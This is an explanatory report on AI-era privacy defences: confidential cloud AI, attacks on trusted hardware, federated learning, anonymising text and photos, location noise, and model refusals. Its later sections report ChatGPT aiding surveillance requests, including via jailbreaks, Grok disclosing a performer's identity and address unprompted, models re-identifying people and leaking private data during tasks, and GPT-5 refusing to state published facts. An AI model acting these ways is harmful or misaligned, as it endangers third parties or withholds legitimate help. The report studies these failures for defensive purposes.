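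They also tested the tokens and found that the service was less strict than its documentation says. They could use a one-time token between two and five times. The servers accepted tokens from a different device and did not check the signature on the longer-lived credential. An extra value stored with each token could let a server work out which requests came from the same credential, although only the server that handles a request receives all the data needed to do this. None of these flaws exposes the email, but they weaken the promise that nobody can link a user's requests. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the system.

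Users also gave up some quality. On a standard test of general knowledge between December 2025 and March 2026, Apple's server model scored roughly 17 to 23 percentage points below the best model on a public leaderboard. Apple has since worked with Google on stronger models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026), the most demanding tasks will run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips, and phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved. The protections were to reach full strength gradually over that summer. Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

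### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Its uses include Magic Cue, a Pixel 10 feature that suggests information from a user's emails and messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same parts, including outside relays, anonymous tokens and servers that staff cannot log in to. AMD processors handle the request on its way to the model, which runs on Google's own AI chips.

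The main difference is who checks the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group, reports on a review that Google commissioned. The phone trusts a key that Google stores, and an internal Google system checks servers' attestations before deciding which of them may use that key. A rogue administrator would find it very hard to get round this, but Google as a whole could do it by approving a modified server that copied users' data elsewhere.

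Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips could always add a hidden way to extract the data. Apple could do this too, but its public log makes it much easier for outsiders to detect one form of cheating, a change to the software. In November 2025 Google published only the fingerprints of its programs, and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations and the programs later.

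The review also found that, in some conditions, someone might be able to identify users of the relay by comparing the timing of traffic. Google replied that the number of people using the service at once would make it difficult to match a request to a person. The review did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps, so it is not evidence that the hardware is secure.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

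A trusted execution environment slows processing only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. Researchers keep breaking the hardware's security, which is a greater concern than the lost speed.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2025) | AMD servers | Makes a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses lead to the same data |
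| Battering RAM (2025) | Servers with DDR4 memory | Achieves the same effect with a device costing about $50, after the server's start-up checks |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel's older SGX system | Taps the connection between processor and memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Taps that connection and recovers secret keys |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD's Milan processors | Uses software alone to extract the secret behind the chip's attestation key |

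*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, lists the first two attacks, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites WireTap.

TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it undermines the check that a phone makes before sending data. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). A protected processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers recovered the signing key by watching for repeated results while the processor signed an attestation. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical contents, which passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They could also run AI programs outside any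 protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's secure mode.

SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to a server, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says the attacker also needs control of its operating system. Few hackers have both, but the company that runs the data centre does, and a government that can give it orders might too. A trusted execution environment is supposed to keep these attackers out. Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to resist such attacks, and neither plans a fix.

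BadFuse is worse in one respect, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker can carry it out without opening the machine. The attack affects an older generation of AMD processors, so an assessor should ask a provider exactly which chips it uses.

None of these attacks targeted Apple's own chips. But the servers Apple uses in Google's data centres contain Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and Apple has added protections. It keeps a permanent ledger of the machines and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from the hardware of at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough. However, Google runs the buildings and makes the Titan security chip in those servers, so it would have a much better chance of defeating these checks than an outsider.

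### Federated learning and the masked sum

Companies also want to use their users' data to improve their models. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes from many phones, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. Google trains the word suggestions on its Gboard keyboard this way. The method keeps training data on the phone, but it does not hide questions that users later send to a server.

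An individual update can reveal a lot, so the server should see only the total. Bonawitz and colleagues described a way to do this, called secure aggregation, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Suppose three phones have updates of 5, 3 and 9 for one parameter. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. All sums wrap around at 100, so −86 becomes 14.

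| Phone | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 5 | + 40 (with Ben), + 25 (with Chloe) | 70 |
| Ben's | 3 | − 40 (with Ana), + 70 (with Chloe) | 33 |
| Chloe's | 9 | − 25 (with Ana), − 70 (with Ben) | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 117, which wraps to 17 |

The server receives 70, 33 and 14. Each number on its own could stand for any true value, but the masks cancel when the server adds the numbers. If Ben and Chloe told the server their values, it could subtract them from the total and learn Ana's, so the method needs many participants who do not all collude with the server.

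If Chloe's phone loses its connection, her masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore share pieces of the secrets behind their masks with one another beforehand, so that if enough phones stay connected, they can together help the server remove hers. With 1,024 phones and an update of about a million parameters, each phone in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol sends about 1.7 times as much data as it would without masks.

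Google has also begun to use trusted hardware for some of this work. To compile usage statistics from Private AI Compute, it processes individual records inside AMD's trusted execution environment, which releases only anonymous totals. This removes the need for the masks, but users must then rely on the hardware that the attacks above have broken.

### How an update leaks training data

The simplest leak requires only division. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from three numbers, and its first layer calculates:

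output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the person's data, and training adjusts the *w* values and *b*. For a single record, the change to each *w* is proportional to *g* × *x*, and the change to *b* is proportional to *g*, where *g* measures how much the output contributed to the error. Suppose Ana's phone trains on her age (47), resting pulse (72) and daily cigarettes (10), and *g* is 0.02. Her update is 0.94, 1.44 and 0.20 for the *w* values, and 0.02 for *b*. Dividing the first three by the last gives 47, 72 and 10.

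If the phone trains on several records before sending an update, division gives only a mixture of them. An attacker can instead start with random data, calculate the update it would produce and adjust the data until that update matches the phone's. Zhu, Liu and Han used this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) to recover recognisable pictures and sentences from small batches, but larger batches make recovery harder. Keyboard models can leak in a simpler way, because many store a separate row of numbers for each word. If only the rows for words that someone typed change, the update reveals those words, though not their order.

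Secure aggregation blocks these attacks only if the server behaves honestly. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022), Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed how a dishonest server can get round it. The server sends Ana the normal model and sends everyone else a tampered version that produces updates of zero. The masks still work, but the total is Ana's update alone. Phones could prevent this by checking that they all received the same model. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, also limits what the server can learn from Ana's update if each phone adds enough noise before sending. Unlike masking, it also protects people from attacks on the finished model.

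### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers that it cannot read. In a toy version for addition, a phone hides the numbers 12 and 30 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 25, then sends the server 52 and 55. The server adds these and returns 107. The phone subtracts 65, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 42.

Real systems can also multiply, which a language model must do billions of times for each word. They hide the data with random noise that grows with every calculation. The server has to keep reducing the noise so that the answer can still be recovered, and this takes a great deal of computing. Models also use functions that these systems can only approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications.

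The method is fast enough for small tasks. Since 2024, Apple's Photos app has used it to recognise landmarks. The phone turns part of a picture into a list of numbers and encrypts the list, which Apple's server compares with a database of landmarks without decrypting it. Apple switched the feature on by default, and some users objected that the company had not asked them before sending data derived from their photographs, even in encrypted form.

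The encryption can also fail if a developer uses it carelessly. In *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021), Li and Micciancio showed that someone who sees a few decrypted results from one popular scheme may be able to work out the secret key. An app that uses such a scheme should therefore not share its exact decrypted results with the server.

This method is still too slow for everyday use with language models. Salemi and Zamani say it often makes them more than 1,000 times slower, and that no major provider offers it. At 1,000 times slower, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 83 minutes. Anderson and colleagues also judge the method many orders of magnitude too slow for AI services.

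A related approach divides the calculation among several companies, none of which can read the data unless they collude. *PUMA* (2023) used it to run a language model with seven billion parameters and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, an answer of 250 tokens, about the average length in the P³ tests, would take about 21 hours. A system ten times faster would still need about two hours.

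### Which attackers each option shuts out

None of these options protects someone from a stranger who reads her public posts or from a government that buys location records her apps have already sold.

| Option | Attackers it shuts out | Attackers it does not shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | The AI provider and anyone who breaks into its servers | An app or device maker whose software reports its conclusions; malware on the device |
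| Split generation | An AI provider that wants the stored profile | An AI provider that makes inferences from the question and the corrected answer |
| Trusted execution environment | Most of the provider's staff, and intruders without access to the hardware | An operator or state that can tamper with the server or forge its attestation; in Google's version, Google as a whole |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | An honest server that is curious about one person's update | A server that sends out tampered models; anyone who attacks the finished model, unless training adds noise |
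| Homomorphic encryption | The server's operator, even with physical access | The app that decrypts the answer; malware on the device |

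## Removing clues before text, photographs and location records are shared

On-device processing and encryption cannot protect a forum comment or holiday photograph that its owner wants strangers to see, so the owner has to change it before sharing it. The same applies to a hospital that publishes interviews with patients or a company that releases movement records.

### Why deleting names is not enough

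Most anonymisation tools find and mask names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items in a text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a comment that contains none of these. Its writer recalls walking past after final exams to see the "left shark" live. The left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so an LLM can infer where the writer lived.

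A tool can also remove half the clues without protecting the writer. If a woman writes that she was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now, either detail is enough to work out her age. On 426 Reddit profiles, masking with Microsoft's Azure service lowered GPT-4's accuracy at inferring eight personal attributes only from 86.7% to 66.3%.

### How well people protect their own text

Editing by hand works about as badly. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information, such as the names and numbers that tools mask), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested 240 American adults on short comments from the synthetic SynthPAI collection. Each comment exposed one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely an LLM was to infer each of the eight. They recognised the exposed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst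 on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment exposed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that attribute while keeping the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details with placeholders or vaguer words, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it found anything to replace. People would probably do worse than 28% in everyday life, where nobody tells them which attribute they are exposing.

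Many rewrites changed the wording but left the clue. A taxi driver's comment said that people respected the writer more for driving them around. One participant changed this to giving them rides, which revealed the occupation just as clearly. When rewriting a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the city by mentioning only a local ghost story and an executed man.

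Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, and replacing it with something more general worked 67%. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these figures are useful for ranking the strategies but overstate how often each one works.

### Adversarial anonymisation

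Staab and colleagues' method, adversarial anonymisation, uses a model's skill at inference to find the clues that people and masking tools miss:

1. One model guesses the attributes that the writer wants to hide and explains which words led to each guess.
2. Another model rewrites those words, usually by making them more general.
3. The first model attacks the new version without seeing the old one.
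4. The two repeat the process, ideally until the guesses are no better than the baseline. In practice, they stop when the first model finds nothing more to infer or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a woman wants to hide her home town and occupation.

| Text | The model's guesses and clues |
|---|---|
| Original: "Missed the last vaporetto after my shift at the glassworks, so my husband fetched me in his brother's boat." | Venice, whose water buses are called vaporetti; a glassmaker, from "glassworks" |
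| After round one: "Missed the last boat after my shift at the factory, so my husband fetched me in his brother's boat." | Still Venice, one of few cities where people commute by boat and can borrow one from a relative; a factory worker |
| After round two: "Missed my last ride home after work, so my husband came to fetch me." | A large city, as it would guess for most writers; no particular occupation |

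The second round hides the city but also removes the boat, which made the story worth telling. The word "husband" stays because she did not ask to hide her marriage.

With GPT-4 both guessing personal details and rewriting the text, Staab and colleagues reduced the attacker's accuracy on the Reddit profiles to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Five rewrites by GPT-4 without seeing the guesses protected the writers less than two rounds of the full method. The method hid precise facts best. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46%.

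Fifty people compared the rewritten texts with Azure's masked ones, scoring both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for Azure's, and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.47. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

Some of the remaining 41.6% accuracy comes from stereotypes rather than leakage. After the rewriting model had removed every mention of one writer's sex, the attacker still guessed "female" because the post was about lipstick. Without a baseline for each attribute, nobody can tell how much of the accuracy comes from such guesses.

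### Two methods from 2026

Yan and colleagues also give the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced a language model and a step-by-step account of how each guess follows from the text. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, first have a model identify the writer's purpose, then keep the details that serve it. Someone asking for advice about a newborn, for example, has to mention the baby. Both teams compared their methods with the original, and the table shows the attacker's accuracy.

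| Test | No defence | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: SynthPAI, attacked by GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Yan and colleagues: SynthPAI, attacked by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |
| Shen and colleagues: Reddit profiles | 65.0% | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Shen and colleagues: SynthPAI | 60.7% | 33.4% | 41.0% |

Yan and colleagues' method hides more and keeps the text almost as useful. An LLM judge scored its texts 87 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 88 for the original method's. Shen and colleagues' method mainly preserves more of the text. It scored 0.92 out of 1 for usefulness on both collections, against 0.79 and 0.72 for the original method, but it hid less on SynthPAI. Its protection also varied by attribute. On the Reddit profiles, the accuracy of inferences fell from 59% to 10% for location but did not fall for income. Shen and colleagues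 say their method gives no guarantee for the worst case.

Yan and colleagues' method can also add a string of characters to the text to make a model decline to guess. A program finds the string by trying random changes and keeping those that make a refusal more likely. On another set of synthetic comments, the string alone cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7%. Qwen 2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the researchers searched for strings that led it to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. These strings cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

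This part of the defence is fragile. The search for strings needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could not tailor strings to GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who suspects a string can also remove it. When GPT-4o cleaned the posts first, accuracy rose again to 23.6% for Llama 2 and from zero to 33.9% for Llama 3.1. Rewriting is more robust because it removes the clues from the post.

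Masking is still useful for court papers and patient records, where a rewriting model might alter a fact. But an assessor should run an inference test on the masked version before anyone publishes it.

### Photographs

Deleting a photograph's EXIF data removes its stored coordinates but leaves every visible clue. The photographs in Shi and colleagues' test had no EXIF data, yet the better model placed about a quarter of them within a kilometre of where they were taken. The GeoGuessr test that hid half of each view suggests that cropping helps only if it removes the decisive clue.

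Painting over the clues also gives little protection. After Shi and colleagues used software to find and remove them, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of pictures within a kilometre of the correct location, down from 17.0%, and 44.0% within 25 km, down from 48.4%. Plants, roads and buildings still indicated the right area.

GeoShift replaces the location clues in a picture with false ones that agree with one another. A model picks a distant place with a similar climate and landscape, then changes a few small details to match it. In a picture of a ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, turned "Berkeley" into "Sydney" and swapped the American flag for an Australian one. GPT-5-mini placed only 2.5% of the altered pictures within a kilometre of their true location and 9.1% within 25 km. Protecting a picture took about 36 seconds and cost 6 cents. The edits work better than the false clues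 planted against the dossier-writing agent, probably because they replace the true clues instead of appearing alongside them. But they also falsify the picture, so it can't be used as news or evidence.

A less visible approach changes many pixels slightly to mislead a model. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, shifted each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They could not inspect the internals of commercial models, so they calculated changes that confuse freely available image models and relied on other models sharing the weakness. The share of street views that GPT-4o placed within a kilometre fell from 7.3% to 1.1%, but Gemini 2.5's share fell only from 8.7% to 4.7%. The protection largely survived blurring and the JPEG compression that many websites apply to uploaded pictures.

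Newer models are a bigger problem for GeoShield than compression. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoShield's changes on models released after GeoShield. With the changes, GPT-5.4 named the right city for 17.1% of pictures, down from 39.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so for 33.2%, down from 51.3%. People also noticed the changes and rated the pictures' quality at 2.5 out of 5.

GeoCloak edits signs and other small clues first, and adds pixel changes only for what editing cannot hide. It reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at locating pictures to 13.8%, and people rated its pictures 4.4 out of 5. It typically takes about eight minutes and costs about 32 cents per picture. Wu and colleagues left out pictures dominated by famous landmarks, which are harder to disguise.

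In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) alter the compressed description of a picture's content that an image generator stores. They use a model trained to match pictures with GPS coordinates to find what to disrupt. They report that five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, placed fewer than 5% of the altered pictures within a kilometre of their true location, and that the protection withstood attempts to remove the changes. As with GeoShield, the protection may not work against later models, which could then locate pictures that are already public.

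Some of these tools send the photograph, and sometimes its true location, to an AI provider. Users can keep more of the work on their own computers, but the tools then hide the location less well. When a smaller local model planned GeoShift's edits, Gemini 3 Flash placed 9.3% of the pictures within a kilometre of their true location, compared with 3.8% when an online model planned them. Even with the local model, the editing ran online.

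### Adding noise to a location

A weather app does not need to know which house its user is in, so the phone can add noise to the location before sending it. In *Geo-indistinguishability* (2013), Andrés and colleagues adapted differential privacy for this purpose. Suppose two places, *x* and *x′*, are *d* metres apart, and *S* is any set of points that the phone might report. The noise must satisfy:

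Pr[report in *S* from *x*] ≤ e^(ε × *d*) × Pr[report in *S* from *x′*]

Here ε is a privacy budget per metre. The limit loosens as the distance between two possible locations grows, so the reported location hides which of several nearby houses someone is in but still shows the city.

With ε at 0.01 per metre, the standard form of noise moves the reported point by 200 metres on average, in a random direction. A report can then be at most 1.6 times as likely to come from the user's house as from one 50 metres away, and at most 2.7 times as likely as from one 100 metres away. For a house a kilometre away, the limit is about 22,000, so the report can still reveal the user's neighbourhood. That is accurate enough for a weather forecast, but it would often send a taxi to the wrong street. The same noise gives less protection in the countryside, because a farmhouse may have no other homes within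 200 metres, while a city flat may have hundreds.

Repeated reports from home weaken the protection. If the phone adds fresh noise every night, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel when an attacker averages the reports. The average is typically about 40 metres from the house after 30 nights, and about 11 metres after a year. The ε values also add up, reaching 0.3 per metre after 30 reports. For a house 50 metres away, this raises the limit from 1.6 to more than three million.

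The phone can prevent this averaging by choosing one noisy point for home and reusing it. But a point that recurs every night links the reports to one household. The user's other stops also form a pattern that can be unique even when each location is coarse. Noise therefore protects an address better than it protects a long movement record.

Some fitness apps hide the part of a run near the user's home. In *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (2022), Dhondt and colleagues showed that an attacker could often work out the hidden address from the data still shared, including the run's total distance.

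### Testing a defence before relying on it

A defence can look better than it is when the model used to build it is also used to test it. Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide the rewriting of text and to judge the result in their main test. Wu and colleagues built GeoCloak with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which afterwards identified the right city for 9.5% of the pictures. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it for 13.8%. An assessor should test with the strongest model available and repeat the test when a better one appears.

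The test should also assume that the attacker knows the method. When Shi and colleagues allowed Gemini 3 Flash three guesses per GeoShift picture, the share it located within 1 km rose from 3.8% to 9.0%, and within 25 km from 12.0% to 23.6%. Three guesses would help with any picture, so only part of that rise reflects a weakness in GeoShift. Stronger evidence of a weakness is that in 65% of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model detected contradictory clues and rejected the edits. Contradictions are easier to spot when someone posts several pictures of one street and the software makes each look like a different city.

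An assessor should therefore run the attack on everything a person plans to share together, not on one item at a time. A clue that is harmless in one comment may reveal something private when combined with clues from hundreds of others. Staab and colleagues' profiles contained at most about 700 words each, whereas the very active Reddit users in the AutoProfiler study had written about 36,000.

Usefulness needs a separate test, preferably with people who use the result for its intended purpose. For a post that asks for advice, the test could be whether readers can still give good advice after the rewrite. Automatic scores can miss obvious damage. When Yan and colleagues appended strings to posts, the altered posts scored 98% for similarity to the originals, although a comment ending in random word fragments would probably puzzle readers.

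### Text that is already public

Rewriting a post does not change the copies other people have already made. For example, the Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' tests were already in several large public collections. An attacker who compares a copy with the edited post can see what the author wanted to hide. Attackers can also search the copies years later, using better models to find clues that current ones miss.

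Deleting an old post still helps against a stranger who looks only at the live page. But if someone has copied a 2019 post that names the author's town, leaving the town out of her new posts on the same account won't hide it. She would need a new account, and would have to avoid her usual subjects and details there because they could link the two accounts.

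## Limiting what AI models and assistants do with personal data

Once other people have copied someone's posts, editing the originals no longer protects her. AI companies still have some control over how their models use the copied information. They can train a model to refuse to profile her, limit which of her details an assistant passes on, and forbid customers to use the model against her.

### How often models refuse

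*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three points at which a provider can stop a request. A filter can block the request before it reaches the model, the model can decline in its own words, or another filter can withhold the finished answer. Users see only the combined result of these three steps.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested whether ChatGPT would help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, they submitted 110 requests through its public website, logged out and in a fresh session each time. Half stated the task plainly, and half used jailbreaks, which are framings meant to get around a model's safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction. One person read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help.

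| Type of request | Requests | Share that got substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Planning equipment, such as camera networks | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling, locating or unmasking individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private attributes, such as health | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
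| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |
| All | 110 | 66% |

ChatGPT often helped with plainly worded requests. It helped with 33 of 55 (60%), and with eight more when the researchers repeated the failed requests with a short standard prefix. It also helped with 40 of 55 jailbreak requests (73%), but those described different tasks, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of jailbreaking. Of those 40 answers, 35 contained neither a legal or ethical caution nor a less intrusive alternative.

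Some answers partly helped and partly refused. In one, ChatGPT explained a method for sorting people by their political views but declined to write the program, which would hardly hinder a capable programmer. In four others, it stated a refusal and then supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Two automatic graders used in other safety tests rated all four as largely harmless, so an assessor who relies on such graders should also read a sample of the refusals.

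The 66% is not ChatGPT's general rate of compliance, because Hussain and Vincent developed their requests by trial and error against ChatGPT and included engineering tasks that many firms legitimately need done. With 12 to 18 requests per category, grading two answers differently would move that category's rate by 11 to 17 percentage points. The researchers also did not compare the answers with what a web search would find, so nobody knows how much extra help the answers would give an attacker.

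Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. Anthropic tests its models on tracking and surveillance requests over several turns of conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. That result covers every subject in Anthropic's usage policy, not surveillance alone. Safety instructions added on the company's own website improved the answers, so a firm using the same model without them may get different behaviour.

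### Requests to unmask someone

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested re-identification in a more controlled way. Each test gave a model two invented tables of ten people each. One table was anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request, then repeated the tests with an added instruction to protect privacy. The table shows how often the model identified the shared person with and without that instruction.

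| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis, such as whether reviewers spend more | 40%, then 5% | 13%, then 0% | 77%, then 7% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48%, then 7% | 85%, then 0% | 92%, then 7% |
| One particular customer's anonymous record | 72%, then 20% | 85%, then 2% | 98%, then 3% |

The first row is the most surprising because nobody had asked the models to identify anyone. But Ko and colleagues chose tasks that needed both tables, and matching people across them is a natural way to find out whether reviewers spend more. An analyst at the company might have done the same. The lower rows are clearer evidence that the models did not see re-identification as a reason to refuse.

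The added instruction worked well and only slightly reduced the models' task-completion scores on ordinary analyses, by between 0.05 and 0.10 out of 1. Claude 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 when the user wanted a particular customer's record, but completing that task was nearly the same as breaching the customer's privacy. Such an instruction helps only when the company deploying the model wants to include it, since attackers who write their own instructions will leave it out.

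### Why refusals are hard to draw

An attacker can split profiling into steps that each look harmless. Hussain and Vincent think ChatGPT's 92% rate on combined requests reflects a failure to detect that such steps together amount to profiling. A model that assessed the whole conversation would do better, but not if the attacker spread the steps over several accounts.

The same request can also come from someone with a good reason, such as a woman who needs to know whether a man under a restraining order has moved nearby. The model cannot check her story. A rule that refuses every such request blocks her as well as the stalker, along with many harmless questions. When *ToolSmith* (2026) tested AI search agents, GPT-5 declined to say who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even if the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. As a result, it scored below a far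 smaller model on some tests. Even the people who had read their own AI-written dossiers disagreed about what a model should refuse.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the Llama models behind Priva-See, and run it without a provider's filters. The model's own refusals remain, but a skilled user can remove them with further training. Refusals are therefore most useful against people who give up easily, probably including many angry former partners.

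### What Grok gave away

xAI's chatbot Grok lacked even that obstacle. Futurism asked it for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. It gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten and current work addresses for four more, as Sherman (2026) recounts. Futurism found that rival chatbots had at least some working safeguards.

In February 2026 Grok publicly disclosed the legal name of an adult performer who had used a stage name since 2012. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, it also gave her birthdate, and nobody had asked for either. CyberScoop reports that Grok gave her address rather than her birthdate. Impersonation accounts then appeared, along with stolen content reposted under her legal name. She said other companies' AI scrapers had spread the information across the internet.

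Training a model to refuse requests for legal names would not have prevented this, because nobody asked for one. A filter on the finished answer might have caught it, but the filter would have to treat a name as dangerous in a reply to the performer's audience even though the same name is harmless on a payslip.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a general account of that difference in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, the norms of the setting in which someone shares information continue to apply to it, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. To judge a flow, one must specify five things: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is sent. The performer's bank could properly hold her legal name, but Grok sent it to a different recipient on different terms.

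Suppose a woman's AI assistant has read a letter from her hospital saying that she has coeliac disease, which makes gluten harmful to her, and that she takes an antidepressant. She asks it to book dinner with a colleague.

| Detail | To the restaurant | To the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number of people | Yes | Yes |
| One guest must avoid even traces of gluten | Yes | Only if she agrees |
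| She has coeliac disease | No, unless she agrees | No, unless she agrees |
| She takes an antidepressant | No | No |

The assistant has to give the kitchen the dietary instruction it needs without revealing the user's diagnosis, and keep that instruction out of her colleague's calendar invitation. If the assistant could not share any health information, the kitchen would not get the instruction and the meal would make her ill. But it would send the restaurant her diagnosis if it followed a rule to share whatever might be useful.

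Even if an assistant chooses perfectly what to share, it cannot control how the recipient uses the information. When it sends a restaurant the note "no traces of gluten" through a booking platform, the restaurant is expected to use the note only for that meal. But the platform can store the note in the user's profile and infer that she has coeliac disease.

### Testing whether assistants over-share

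A model can correctly answer that a detail should not be shared, yet still reveal it while carrying out a task. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues asked models whether sharing a detail would be proper, then had them carry out tasks such as writing an email. The models did better on the questions than in the tasks. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%.

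*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a gap between talking and acting. In its tests, a user asked for a message that would reveal a third party's private information. The models refused less often when they had a tool to send the message than when they only had to reply in text, and the size of the drop varied between models. These requests sought the disclosure openly, so testers also need cases where an assistant reveals private information unprompted, such as a booking assistant that volunteers a diagnosis.

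Memory adds to the problem because an assistant that stores more about its user has more to reveal. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested models on invented profiles with more than 100 details per person. Each detail was necessary to share for some tasks and improper to share for others. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. Running each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%. An assessor therefore learns little from finding no leak in one task, and should run many different tasks several times each.

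### Restricting which data reach which tool

A designer can withhold data from a model instead of relying on the model not to disclose it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2024) splits the assistant into two models. The first receives the task and the user's whole file, and selects the data the task needs before any outsider is involved. The second communicates with the outsider and has access only to that selection.

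The split matters most when the outsider lies. If a message claims that a medical emergency requires the user's full history, an ordinary assistant may accept the claim and share it. An assistant based on Gemini Ultra normally protected 94% of the user's data, but only 45% when it received one such message. With the split design it still protected 97%, because the model that read the message held little of the user's data. The split design is less flexible, though, because the second model has to go back to the user if the restaurant asks an unexpected question.

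*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that controls each tool separately. CaMeL labels every piece of data with its origin and the people who may read it. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A line from the hospital letter could go into a private note but not into an email to the restaurant, regardless of the model's output. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant.

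That test measured resistance to hidden instructions like those in the hijacked calendar invitations, so it provides little evidence about everyday over-sharing. Someone must also write the policies. A rule that lets the restaurant receive "dietary needs" still relies on a model to phrase them without naming the disease. Strict limits on tools are worth the drawbacks for medical files and private messages, where the right recipients are few and easy to list.

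### What chatbot sites send to trackers

These controls don't protect a conversation that the chatbot's own website passes to someone else. For *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites of nine chatbot services and the Android apps that eight of them offered. They found 44 outside organisations receiving data, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company.

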